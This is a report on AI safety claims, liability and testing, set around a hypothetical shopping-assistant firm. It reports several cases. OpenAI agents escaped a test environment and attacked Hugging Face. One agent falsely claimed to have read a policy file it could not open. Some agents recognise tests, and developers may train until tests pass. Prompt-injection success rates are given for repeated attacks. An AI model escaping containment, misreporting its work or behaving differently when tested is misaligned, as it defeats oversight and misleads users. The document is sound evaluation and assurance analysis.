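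One objection raised in the discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* is that a ban on misleading statements encourages developers to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. Lyon and Maxwell's model of greenwashing similarly predicts that a penalty for selective disclosure can make a firm go silent. But large developers can't stay entirely silent under SB 53, because they must publish a framework and summaries of their risk assessments. The objection has more force for voluntary statements, such as interviews and blog posts, where a developer's lawyers may well advise saying less.

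### Exaggerated claims to investors

American authorities have brought several cases against companies that exaggerated their AI to investors, a practice known as "AI washing". In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a total of $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated the need for people to take orders. The SEC found that most orders still needed human help, and that for a time another company had owned and operated the technology.

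Nate, a shopping app, is an even closer comparison to the twelve-person firm's assistant. Its founder raised more than $42 million after telling investors that AI completed purchases for customers. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors alleged that contractors had been making the purchases by hand and that the automation rate was practically zero.

These cases are about what AI could do, or whether a company used it at all. Safety washing is different because an agent can be as capable as advertised and still forward a client's contract to a thief. *Agent Washing*, by Chandrasekhar, Pedersen and Rodel, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, covers both problems. It uses "agent washing" for exaggerating an agent's autonomy, reliability or business value, and also for companies that do use agents but don't adequately disclose the risks, including prompt injection and data leaks.

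They advise companies to support their claims about an agent with tests, deployment records and a clear account of where humans must review its work, and warn them not to imply more safety than their controls provide. Model tests alone would not satisfy this advice, because they contain no deployment records or information about human review.

Chandrasekhar and colleagues expect claims about agents to attract more lawsuits than vague claims about AI, because outsiders can check whether an agent really "reviews contracts" or "executes trades". This risk of lawsuits, like a penalty for selective disclosure, may push companies towards vaguer claims. Chandrasekhar and colleagues advise on where lawsuits may arise, and don't report a court decision against a company for overstating an agent's safety.

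### Parts and wholes in environmental law

The 2012 version of the FTC's *Green Guides* says that marketers should specify whether an environmental claim refers to the product, the packaging, a service or only "a portion" of one of these, unless the context makes it clear. In one example, a shower curtain comes in a plastic package labelled "recyclable". The label could refer to either the curtain or the package, so it is deceptive if any significant part of either can't be recycled. The *Green Guides* make an exception for minor components, so a bottle made from recycled plastic can be labelled "recycled" even if its cap is new.

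Under the guides, a company that displays an outside body's certification seal must still have evidence for everything the seal leads customers to believe. Applied to AI, this means the laboratory's testing would not relieve the twelve-person firm of responsibility for the impression its slogan creates. The guides explain how the FTC is likely to apply the general ban on deception, but they are not themselves laws.

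The EU has gone further with Directive 2024/825, which adds to its list of practices that are always unfair to consumers. One addition is making an environmental claim about an entire product, or a trader's entire business, when the claim concerns only one aspect of the product or one activity of the business. For a practice on the list, an authority doesn't have to show that the claim would have changed a typical consumer's decision. Member states must apply the new rules from 27 September 2026.

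The directive's recitals give the example of a product marketed as "made with recycled material" in a way that suggests the whole product is recycled, when only the packaging is. The impression counts even though the claim doesn't include the word "entirely". Similarly, "built on a safety-tested model" can suggest that the whole product was tested, even if only the model was.

A rule for AI would have to settle which parts of an agent are minor. Size and cost would be poor guides, because an agent's permissions may take up only a few lines in a settings file yet can determine whether a malicious email empties the company's account. A more sensible standard would be whether an untested part could change the result the customer cares about. Under that standard, tools, instructions and permissions would not count as minor.

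### Whether the shopping assistant's slogan is legal

| Rule | Does it apply to the slogan? | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| FTC ban on deception | Yes, for sales in the United States | What reasonable customers infer |
| EU law on unfair commercial practices | Yes, for private customers | What an average consumer infers |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | Little: the firm has trained no frontier model |
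| Securities law | Only if the founders use it to raise money | Whether it matters to investors |
| Environmental rules on parts and wholes | No | None: the claim isn't environmental |

The FTC's rules probably give the clearest answer. If customers take "built on a safety-tested model" to mean that someone tested the assistant, the firm needed evidence for that before it published the slogan, and it has none. The word "tested" makes the firm's position worse because it suggests a particular kind of support. Cost would be a weak excuse if a basic test takes about 50 hours of work, as estimated earlier. The FTC could still act on the slogan even though the studio is a business, since Evolv's customers included schools.

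The firm's best defence is that the slogan names the part it describes. The *Green Guides* ask marketers to specify which portion of the product a claim covers, and the word "model" arguably does so. This defence works if customers know that a model is only one part of an assistant, which many probably don't. But the FTC's case would be weak if most small-business customers in a survey said they learned nothing from the slogan about the assistant's own safety.

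Companies can defend vague praise as "puffery", arguing that it contains no factual claim. This defence applies less readily to the slogan, and it would suit "easy to trust" better than a statement about tests.

In the EU, a true statement can also mislead through its overall presentation, and leaving out important information can be unfair. These rules protect a retired customer who buys the assistant for her own use. The design studio is a trader, so it would have to rely on the separate EU rules about advertising to businesses, on national law or on its contract.

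On its own, the slogan "Our assistant is safety-tested" would be hard to defend under any of these general rules. The firm would be in a much stronger position under all of them if it added next to the slogan, "we have not tested the assistant against malicious emails".

### Investigations and lawsuits since September 2026

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over possible risks to consumers. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that the agency had not said whether it had found any violation.

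In mid-October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that these cover safety incidents, safeguards and marketing materials. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may compare what the companies said with what they knew, although investigators often ask for more than they use. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reported in early November that the FTC had announced no legal action against either company.

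On 14 October, eight attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) summarises the allegation as marketing ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve it. On 17 November, Oregon filed a $2 billion suit accusing OpenAI of lying to parents about ChatGPT's safety (Konnath, 2026, *OpenAI Hit With $2B Suit From Ore. Over Kid Safety Concerns*). These cases concern a product and its maker's claims about it, so they are closer to the shopping assistant's slogan than to anything in the frontier laws.

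California's suit, filed on 16 November, is mainly about how OpenAI develops and tests its models. It followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing, and is suing under its general Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were company reports, not 80 confirmed attacks. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major laboratory had identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI,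 Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted each misleading statement to each customer, the total could be enormous. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to change its practices, which could cost far more than the fines. No court had ruled on the allegations when the suit was reported in November.

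## What evidence would support a safety claim about a product

The twelve-person firm could replace its slogan with a claim about the shopping assistant itself, such as "The assistant will not send a user's private data to a third party." No amount of testing could prove this claim, because it covers every customer, every email and every future version of the product. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, warns that larger companies, too, often test systems on narrow tasks and then make sweeping claims.

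### A claim narrow enough to test

A version that the firm could test might read:

> Version 3.2 of the assistant, with its default tools and with approval required for messages to new recipients, sends a small business's private data to the wrong person in fewer than 1 in 1,000 ordinary tasks.

Each part of the sentence excludes something:

| Part of the claim | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| Version 3.2 | The update due in two weeks |
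| Default tools | An accounting tool that the design studio adds |
| Approval required for new recipients | A studio that has switched approvals off |
| Small businesses | A retired customer with hospital letters in her mailbox |
| Private data sent to the wrong person | Wrong orders, overspending and deleted mail |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | A promise that it will never happen |
| Ordinary tasks | Emails from an attacker |

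Malicious emails need a separate claim, since an attacker chooses what to send and how often.

"Private data" and "the wrong person" are still vague. A seller needs the studio's delivery address but should not see a client's contract. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* by writing yes-or-no criteria for each task. They asked whether an email disclosed an API key (a password that one program uses to access another), rather than whether it disclosed "sensitive information". The firm could similarly check whether any email to a seller contained a client's name, a bank detail or a login code.

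There is no standard failure rate to aim for. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, suggests listing the failures that would be unacceptable at any rate, and fixing and retesting the product whenever one appears. For other failures, it suggests a comparison with the previous version, a similar product or a person doing the same job. For example, the firm could find out how often office managers email the wrong person. A zero-tolerance rule for leaked login codes is also sensible, but it commits the firm to act after a leak and is not evidence that the rate is zero.

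### A short safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil, the railways and high-rise housing followed, each after its own disasters. The regulator sets a goal, and the company, which knows its system best, has to show how it meets it.

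The firm's safety case could fit on a page:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant rarely drafts a message that leaks private data | It rarely does so in tasks like those customers set | Tests with dummy mailboxes | Real mailboxes are messier than the dummy ones |
| Leaking messages to new recipients rarely go out | The scaffold holds them until a person approves | Software tests of the hold, and a trial with office staff | Staff approve without reading |
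| The firm can limit a leak that has begun | It can cancel waiting messages and cut off access | Timed drills | Messages leave before anyone reacts |
| Customers use the version that the firm tested | The firm retests before each release | Release records | The laboratory changes the model without notice |

Writing the argument down exposes weak steps. Suppose the assistant drafts a leaking message to a new recipient in 1% of tasks and staff overlook one such message in ten. Multiplying the two gives 0.1%, about the rate in the claim. But this calculation assumes staff are equally likely to overlook any leak, and the assistant's most plausible drafts may be both the most likely to leak and the hardest to catch. It also omits leaks to existing contacts, which don't go through the approval step.

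The last column follows the practice of listing "defeaters", facts that would undo a claim. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) does this in a long worked case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. The case concludes only that someone could argue the agent is safe to deploy once the company had put the specified controls in place and the evidence had met its objectives. The shopping firm's first draft would probably reach a similarly conditional conclusion, with most of the evidence column still empty.

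Habli and colleagues divide a full safety case into linked arguments about ethics, the whole system, models trained for one purpose, and general-purpose models. The laboratory's tests belong in the last of these, while the firm's table is about the whole system. Habli and colleagues also point out that recent safety cases for the most advanced models have mostly covered a model's capabilities apart from any particular use, so the firm can't use its supplier's safety case in place of its own.

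### Objections to safety cases

Safety cases can become mere paperwork. Habli and colleagues cite the review that highlighted this danger after a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft was lost in Afghanistan in 2006. They also acknowledge critics who find little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. Industries have adopted safety cases largely because they seem sensible.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise researchers on advanced AI for adopting the term "safety case" without much of the method. In much of this work, they say, researchers test a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because nobody found a problem. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights confirm only part of that. Feakins and colleagues also criticise a published example in which a claim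 rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. By their standard, the safety case should include the firm's decision to hold messages to strangers and the reasons for it, and should stay open until the firm retires the product.

Feakins and colleagues also discuss an objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence, from the start of development. But the objection still partly applies to a firm that has already published its slogan, because whoever writes the case knows which conclusion the founders want. A partial remedy is to write down, before any test begins, which results would stop the firm from making the claim.

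### Results without an argument

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published test results and concluded that certain models did not have dangerous capabilities. In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman found in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that the companies mostly failed to explain how the results supported this conclusion, especially for biological and cyber threats.

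OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting for its o3 model. The model did well on one and matched or beat human experts on the rest. OpenAI placed its models only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and it didn't state what result would have changed that judgment. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind gave results from six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human performance.

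Stein-Perlman also thought the companies underestimated their models by testing them badly. Meta had reported low scores on a set of cyber tests. When other researchers let the model reason step by step and use tools, its score on one test rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it counted several attempts instead of one. He mentions in a companion post, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, that someone at Anthropic disagreed with him about whether a single attempt was reasonable on one coding test.

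Readers replied, but no company seems to have answered publicly. On the forum LessWrong, one reader defended Anthropic's high thresholds. He argued that current tests don't require long memory or continued learning, so a model can score well on them and still be of limited use in practice. He agreed that Anthropic should have explained its reasoning. Stein-Perlman doubted that test results had much effect on what companies released. A reader on the EA Forum was more cynical and saw the reports mainly as a signal to the public and shareholders.

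Developers have since replaced the models this criticism concerns, and the reporting may have improved. By 2026 METR, an outside reviewer, was assessing whether the reasoning in part of an Anthropic risk report supported its claims (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026)). But *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compared recent reports with a reporting standard, still found areas where developers disclosed little.

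The shopping firm could make both mistakes on a smaller scale. If it reports only that "the assistant resisted 170 of 200 malicious emails", customers can't tell whether the firm considers 170 good enough. If an employee wrote all 200 emails in an afternoon, a competent thief might do far better, as the researchers who retested Meta's model did.

### When the laboratory's results can be reused

*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) ties each piece of evidence to a particular deployment, set of tests and distribution of tasks, and does not let it transfer to another deployment. Under this strict rule, the firm could not use the laboratory's results in its safety case. This avoids false assurance, but it also discards months of skilled work on questions the firm could never investigate itself.

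A less strict rule would let the firm reuse a result under five conditions:

- The product runs the same version of the model. A shared name is not enough, because a supplier may update the model behind it.
- The safeguards from the laboratory's test are switched on. Substituting a filter from another product won't do. Two companies that tested a customer service chatbot reported that guardrails have to suit their context and that one can't "copy-paste" them, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI assurance reflections, insights and readiness for 2026*.
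- The inputs are comparable. Short typed requests resemble what the office manager types to the assistant, but not a forwarded thread of 40 emails.
- The product gives the model no wider powers than it had in the test.
- The firm repeats a sample of the test on the product itself.

Say the laboratory reports that its model refuses 98% of requests to write threatening letters. The firm puts 100 of those requests to the assistant with sending disabled. If the assistant's true refusal rate were still 98%, it would refuse 95 or fewer about one time in 20. If it refuses 97, the firm can reasonably rely on the laboratory's much larger test. If it refuses 80, the firm's instructions or scaffold have probably changed the model's behaviour, and the firm needs its own figure for the assistant.

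The claim about private data does not meet these conditions if the laboratory tested its model only in conversation, without access to a mailbox or the ability to send anything. The firm would then have to gather the missing evidence itself.

### What the firm has to test itself

Baek and colleagues, from the South Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes, provide the closest published template for such a test. They gave agents built on three unnamed models 12 routine tasks, such as handling a refund, booking a flight and welcoming new employees. The agents had working tools, another language model played the user, and there were no attackers. Each institute built its own test software and ran every task ten times with each model.

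In one task, a customer whose laptop delivery was late pressed the agent for the supplier's name and prices, which the agent was not allowed to share. In Singapore's runs, two of the three models met every criterion for doing the job correctly, but both broke at least one safety criterion in every run. A builder who measured only whether customers got an accurate delivery update would have given both models perfect scores.

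The researchers examined the whole record of each run, including the text of every email, because an agent's final reply may not mention what it sent along the way. They also excluded safety criteria that an agent never had a chance to break, so an agent that sent no email got no credit for keeping secrets out of its emails. This exclusion matters a great deal for weak agents. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes an earlier round with other models, in which one small model never had a chance to break 82% of its safety criteria in the Korean runs.

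For the shopping assistant, the firm would need new evidence on at least six subjects.

Tests of tool use should include tools that fail or return nonsense. In the earlier round, one agent couldn't open the company's data-sharing policy. It claimed to have read the file, invented a policy and followed it.

**Untrusted content.** The firm should place hostile instructions wherever outsiders can write, including emails, attachments, product pages and sellers' replies.

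**Long tasks.** Some tests should last for dozens of steps, and others should resume days later with the assistant's memory intact. Singapore AISI recommends that tests reproduce a product's memory and earlier sessions.

**Approval steps.** The firm can easily test whether the software holds a message to a new recipient for approval. To test the office staff who approve messages, it could hide five drafts that leak information among 100 harmless ones and count how many of the five they approve on a busy afternoon.

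**Stopping.** A tester could press stop while the assistant is writing to ten sellers, and count how many messages still leave.

**Recovery.** After a staged leak, the firm should be able to list what information leaked and who received it, withdraw the assistant's access, and remove any false entries from its memory.

### How many tests are enough

If the assistant leaks data in a share $p$ of tasks, the probability that $n$ independent tests show no leak is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

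$$p_{95} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 tests without a leak, the bound is 0.99%. An assistant that leaked more often than that would have passed all 300 less than 5% of the time. The result sounds reassuring until one multiplies it by the number of tasks. Suppose the firm's customers together give the assistant 10,000 tasks a day:

| Tests without a leak | Upper bound on the leak rate | Leaks a day at that rate |
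|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | about 490 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 1 |

The true rate may be far lower than the bound, but 300 tests can't show that. To support its claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000, the firm needs about 3,000 tests with no leaks. If one test shows a leak, the firm needs about 4,700 tests in total. Checking 3,000 tests by hand at five minutes each would take 250 hours, so the firm would have to automate most of the work or make a more modest claim.

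Automatic checking adds its own errors. When Singapore AISI had people review a tenth of the runs in its earlier round, they disagreed with the language model's safety labels 18% of the time. Some of these disagreements were false alarms, which make a product look worse than it is, but missed leaks are more dangerous. If the checker misses one leak in five, the upper bound on the leak rate after 300 tests with no detected leaks rises from 1.0% to about 1.2%.

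A much larger problem is that the tests may not be independent and may not resemble real use. In Singapore's runs, one model met every safety criterion in all 60 runs of the tasks that Singapore had designed. If the runs are treated as independent, the upper bound on the failure rate is 4.9%. But the runs were six tasks repeated ten times each. If repeating a task adds no information, there are only six independent tests, and the bound is 39%. On the six tasks that South Korea had designed, the same model in the same software broke at least one safety criterion in 22 of 55 completed runs, or 40%. The formula accounts for chance in which tests are drawn from a pool, but it can't correct for a pool that doesn't resemble real use.

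The firm would therefore learn more from 300 different tasks than from 30 tasks repeated ten times, and even more if it based the tasks on customers' actual requests. It should also record how it chose the tasks, so that buyers with unusual needs can judge how far the result applies to them.

### Attackers who try again

If an attack succeeds 1% of the time and every attempt is independent, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is

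$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

An attacker can send 100 emails for almost nothing, so a low success rate per attempt gives a customer little protection. Real attempts also aren't independent, because an attacker can change the next email after one fails and send an email that works to every customer.

Chen and colleagues tested browser agents with up to 64 attempts per task, and their results show how far off the simple calculation can be. The third column below shows what 64 independent attempts at the original rate would have achieved.

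| Model in the agent | Original attack succeeded | Expected after 64 independent attempts | Measured with revised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 93% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 32% | 95% |

Revising the attack worked better than the formula predicted against three models, and about three times as well as predicted against Kimi K2. It worked much less well than predicted against Claude Sonnet 5, perhaps because a few tasks were easy to attack and no revision worked on most of the others. Since the formula was wrong in both directions, the firm can't calculate persistent attackers' success rate from the rate for single attempts. It has to give skilled testers a fixed limit, such as 64 attempts or two days' work, and report how often they succeeded within it.

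Permissions provide stronger evidence here than more tests would. If a rule stops the scaffold from sending anything to an unapproved address, the firm can check that rule with ordinary software tests, and it holds however persuasive an email is. Attackers would then have to fool the approver or go through an address the studio already trusts.

### Agents that recognise a test

These sums also assume that the assistant behaves the same way in tests as in real use. In earlier exercises, Singapore AISI found that agents tended to treat a scenario as artificial when the data included addresses such as bob@example.com or websites hosted on the tester's own machine. The two institutes therefore used realistic names and disguised the local web addresses. Baek and colleagues still observed behaviour suggesting that some agents had detected the simulation.

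The problem seems to be growing. According to *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*, a news summary, the International AI Safety Report found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. An agent that recognises a test might be more careful than usual, or more careless because it assumes the bank details are fake. Because the error could go either way, the firm can't correct its results simply by adding a margin.

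A company can also produce good results without the model recognising anything. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a post by a pseudonymous writer on AI, discusses Anthropic's system card for Claude 4. Anthropic ran the same tests on many snapshots of the model during training and used the results to guide the training. The post suggests an unstated rule to keep training until the model passed enough tests. In that case, the released model was bound to pass most of them, so its passes are weaker evidence about situations outside the tests.

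The firm could do this by accident. An assistant that leaks in 1% of tasks has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests. If the founders adjust a few words in the instructions after every failed round, without changing the true leak rate, and run 300 new tests each time, they have about a 63% chance of at least one clean round in 20. They should report all the rounds and hold back one set of tests until the product is finished.

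### Changes after the test

Results apply to the product as it was during the test. Even a new paragraph of instructions can shift them, so the firm needs a rule for which changes require which tests:

| Change | What the firm should rerun |
|---|---|
| New model version | Everything, including the check on the laboratory's results |
| New instructions or memory settings | Tests of ordinary tasks and malicious emails |
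| New tool | Tests of that tool and of any data it can reach |
| Customer switches approvals off | Nothing, but the claim no longer covers that customer |
| New colour for the checkout button | Nothing |

A company of twelve people won't run 3,000 tests every two weeks. A smaller fixed set, which engineers call a regression set, can reveal large increases in the leak rate. If an update raised the rate to 1%, 300 tests would show at least one leak about 95% of the time. The same 300 tests are of little use for detecting small increases. If the rate doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, the chance of seeing at least one leak would rise only from 26% to 45%.

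CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), from the British government's digital office, treats testing as continuing through deployment and monitoring. For rare leaks in ordinary tasks, monitoring may provide better evidence than the original test, because the mailboxes are real and there is no test for the assistant to detect. If customers agreed to let the firm check 200 randomly chosen tasks a day, it would have checked 3,000 real tasks in 15 days.

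But monitoring finds leaks only after they happen, and a month without leaks may just mean that no attacker was interested. It also requires someone to look at customers' mail, which is a privacy risk. The firm could reduce the harm by releasing each version to 20 customers first. It could also place a fake contract with a unique code in the mailboxes of customers who agree, then block and report any outgoing message that contains the code.

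### Singapore's pilot with real applications

Singapore has tried to find out whether companies can test applications in this way. The regulator IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. The pilot matched 17 organisations that had deployed AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. Its rules required an outside firm to test the application, not just the underlying model. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes applications including chatbots for an airport and a health service, a tool that summarises medical reports, and an assistant for investigating money laundering.

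The participants rarely used standard benchmarks, except to check for offensive or harmful content in applications open to the public. They worried most about accuracy, harmful content and compliance with industry rules, and the details varied with the use. At a fact-checking service, for example, the concern was that attackers would get scam messages labelled as genuine or use prompt injection to disable the service. Thirteen of the 17 participants struggled to find or create suitable test data. Every stage required human experts, from choosing the risks to interpreting the results.

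Testers also learned more by checking the steps inside an application. At Changi General Hospital, the testing firm compared the tool's final recommendation for a patient with a doctor's. It also checked which facts the tool had extracted from the medical reports, then ran those facts through the official decision tree with an ordinary program. The shopping firm could similarly check what the assistant retrieved from the mailbox, what it drafted and what it sent, to find where a leak began.

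Many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, although a few took hundreds. A small firm could manage 50 to 100 hours for a major release. But most testers ran only a few hundred test cases, and even if the product passed them all, the upper bound on its failure rate would be around 1%. In a guest article in the report, a co-founder of the testing company Guardrails AI writes that it takes about 10,000 prompts to have 99.99% confidence of catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. The formula above gives about 92,000, and 10,000 prompts would catch such a failure only 63% of the time.

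The pilot is better evidence that outsiders can test an application than that testing makes applications safer. The organisers did not ask to see the results, so the report can't show how many serious flaws the testers found or whether anyone fixed them. Only three of the 17 applications used a language model to direct an agent's work, and most had a person checking the output. A shopping assistant that acts on its own would be harder to test than almost anything in the pilot. The draft guidelines that followed cover the two risks that matter most to the design studio, data disclosure and vulnerability to attack, according to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*.

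## Independent checks and public disclosure

If the twelve-person firm tests its shopping assistant and publishes the results, customers still have to take the firm's word for them. An outside check can give customers some reason for trust, but only in what the outsider examined, which often doesn't include how the product behaves.

### What the common checks cover

| Check | What outsiders examine | What a buyer may infer | What a buyer may not infer |
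|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | A company's controls over customers' data | An auditor assessed those controls for the systems in the report | Someone gave the agent work and checked what it did |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How a company manages its AI, including policies, responsibilities and risk assessments | The company has a process for finding and handling risks | A particular agent is low-risk |
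| Penetration test | Whether hired specialists can break into certain systems in a limited time | The specialists found the flaws in their report | Nobody else could find more |
| Bug bounty | Whatever outsiders choose to look for | The company accepts reports of flaws and may pay for them | Anyone has looked |
| Third-party model evaluation | A model's capabilities and behaviour | The model did or did not do certain things in those tests | A product built on it will do the same |
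| AIUC-1 certificate | A particular agent, through an audit and simulated attacks | An auditor assessed that agent against the standard | The agent rarely fails, or is safe in every customer's set-up |

A SOC 2 Type 1 report assesses the design of a company's controls on a given date, while a Type 2 report also assesses whether the controls worked over a period of months. A buyer should prefer a Type 2 report, but neither type shows whether an agent obeys a malicious email. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't show this either, because a company could follow its risk process, record that its agent obeys 15% of such emails, and still decide to sell it.

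The scope of a penetration test matters more than the fact that one took place. If the testers attacked only the login page, they learned nothing about the agent. The specialists who attacked Perplexity's Comet, by contrast, gave it hostile web pages to summarise. The office manager at the design studio could ask the firm whether its testers sent the assistant any emails.

Staufer and colleagues found bug bounties or programmes for reporting flaws for 18 of the 30 agents in their Index. With a bounty, people can keep reporting flaws long after a hired tester has finished. However, an absence of reports may only mean that the reward was too small to interest anyone, and a company can exclude prompt injection from its bounty.

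Outside evaluations of models have led to improvements. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that British and American government testers found safety problems in models before release, and that developers then addressed them. But evaluators have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three problems with this: a model can cause harm inside the company long before release, many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it benefits if laboratories give evaluators more access, but its argument is sound.

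### A certificate written for agents

AIUC-1 comes closest to the check the office manager wants. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a venture-backed startup, launched this standard in 2025. It has more than 50 controls covering safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. Auditors assess certified agents every year, and technical tests are repeated every quarter. According to Sensiba, a firm that promotes the certification, the process begins with deciding which product or agent to assess.

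This makes AIUC-1 more informative about an agent than SOC 2, but a buyer would still need the report behind the certificate. Two agents could both pass even if one obeyed far more malicious emails than the other. The firm also updates the assistant every two weeks, so it would release about six versions between quarterly retests. If the auditor tested the assistant with payment approvals on, the result would not apply to a studio that had turned them off.

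BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* advertises that certification helps companies demonstrate that their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment". This wording doesn't specify the kind of deployment, so it applies equally to a florist and a hospital. A certified firm would mislead fewer people if it wrote, for example, "In October an auditor assessed version 3.2, with its default tools, against AIUC-1", and linked to the findings.

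A buyer should also consider who runs the standard. arc42's *AIUC-1* notes that the standard is a commercial initiative driven by one small company. That company gains when more businesses seek certification, which could tempt it to make the standard easier to pass. If it also insures the agents, as its name suggests, it would lose money when they fail, which gives it a reason to be strict.

### Four levels of assurance

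The term "independently audited" can describe three weeks of querying a model or several years of auditing inside a company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference clear. They want auditors to have secure access to non-public information so that they can assess developers' systems and practices and check their safety claims.

| Level | Duration | Access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Rough cost |
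|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some access to the model's internals; test logs, incident records and staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
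| AAL-3, high | Years | Full access to models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

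Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if companies and others soon invested heavily in the necessary technology. They recommend AAL-1 as the general minimum for the most capable AI, and AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced companies.

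The levels differ most in how much the auditor relies on the company. Suppose a company reports that its model refuses 98% of requests for threatening letters. At AAL-1, an auditor might send the model some requests and otherwise accept the company's account of its tests. At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat a sample of the company's tests, ask staff how they chose which results to report, and check that the tested model is the one customers use.

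The level describes confidence in the audit's conclusion, not the company's safety. An AAL-3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a developer's safeguards are terrible, so "We completed an AAL-3 audit" would be a poor safety claim unless the company also published the auditor's conclusion.

An audit can also be right about what it examined and still mislead people. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error", which means treating a part of something as if it were enough to judge the whole. They describe four ways it can happen:

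- An auditor examines a company's best-known system and misses a riskier one, such as an internal tool with wider permissions.
- The company changes a filter, tool or instruction after the audit, so the result no longer describes the system in use.
- Each component is safe alone, but the components are unsafe together. A model that refuses harmful requests in chat may still cause harm in an agent that takes many steps.
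- The public product is secure, but the systems behind it are not, and a thief steals the model itself and runs it without safeguards.

Customers who read the slogan "built on a safety-tested model" may make the same kind of mistake. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues want every audit to state its assumptions and to expire automatically when an important one stops being true.

Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the company behind AIUC-1, all of which could gain from more demand for audits. This is a reason to be cautious about the paper's case for more auditing. It is less of a problem for the levels themselves, because their descriptions openly state how much the cheaper audits miss.

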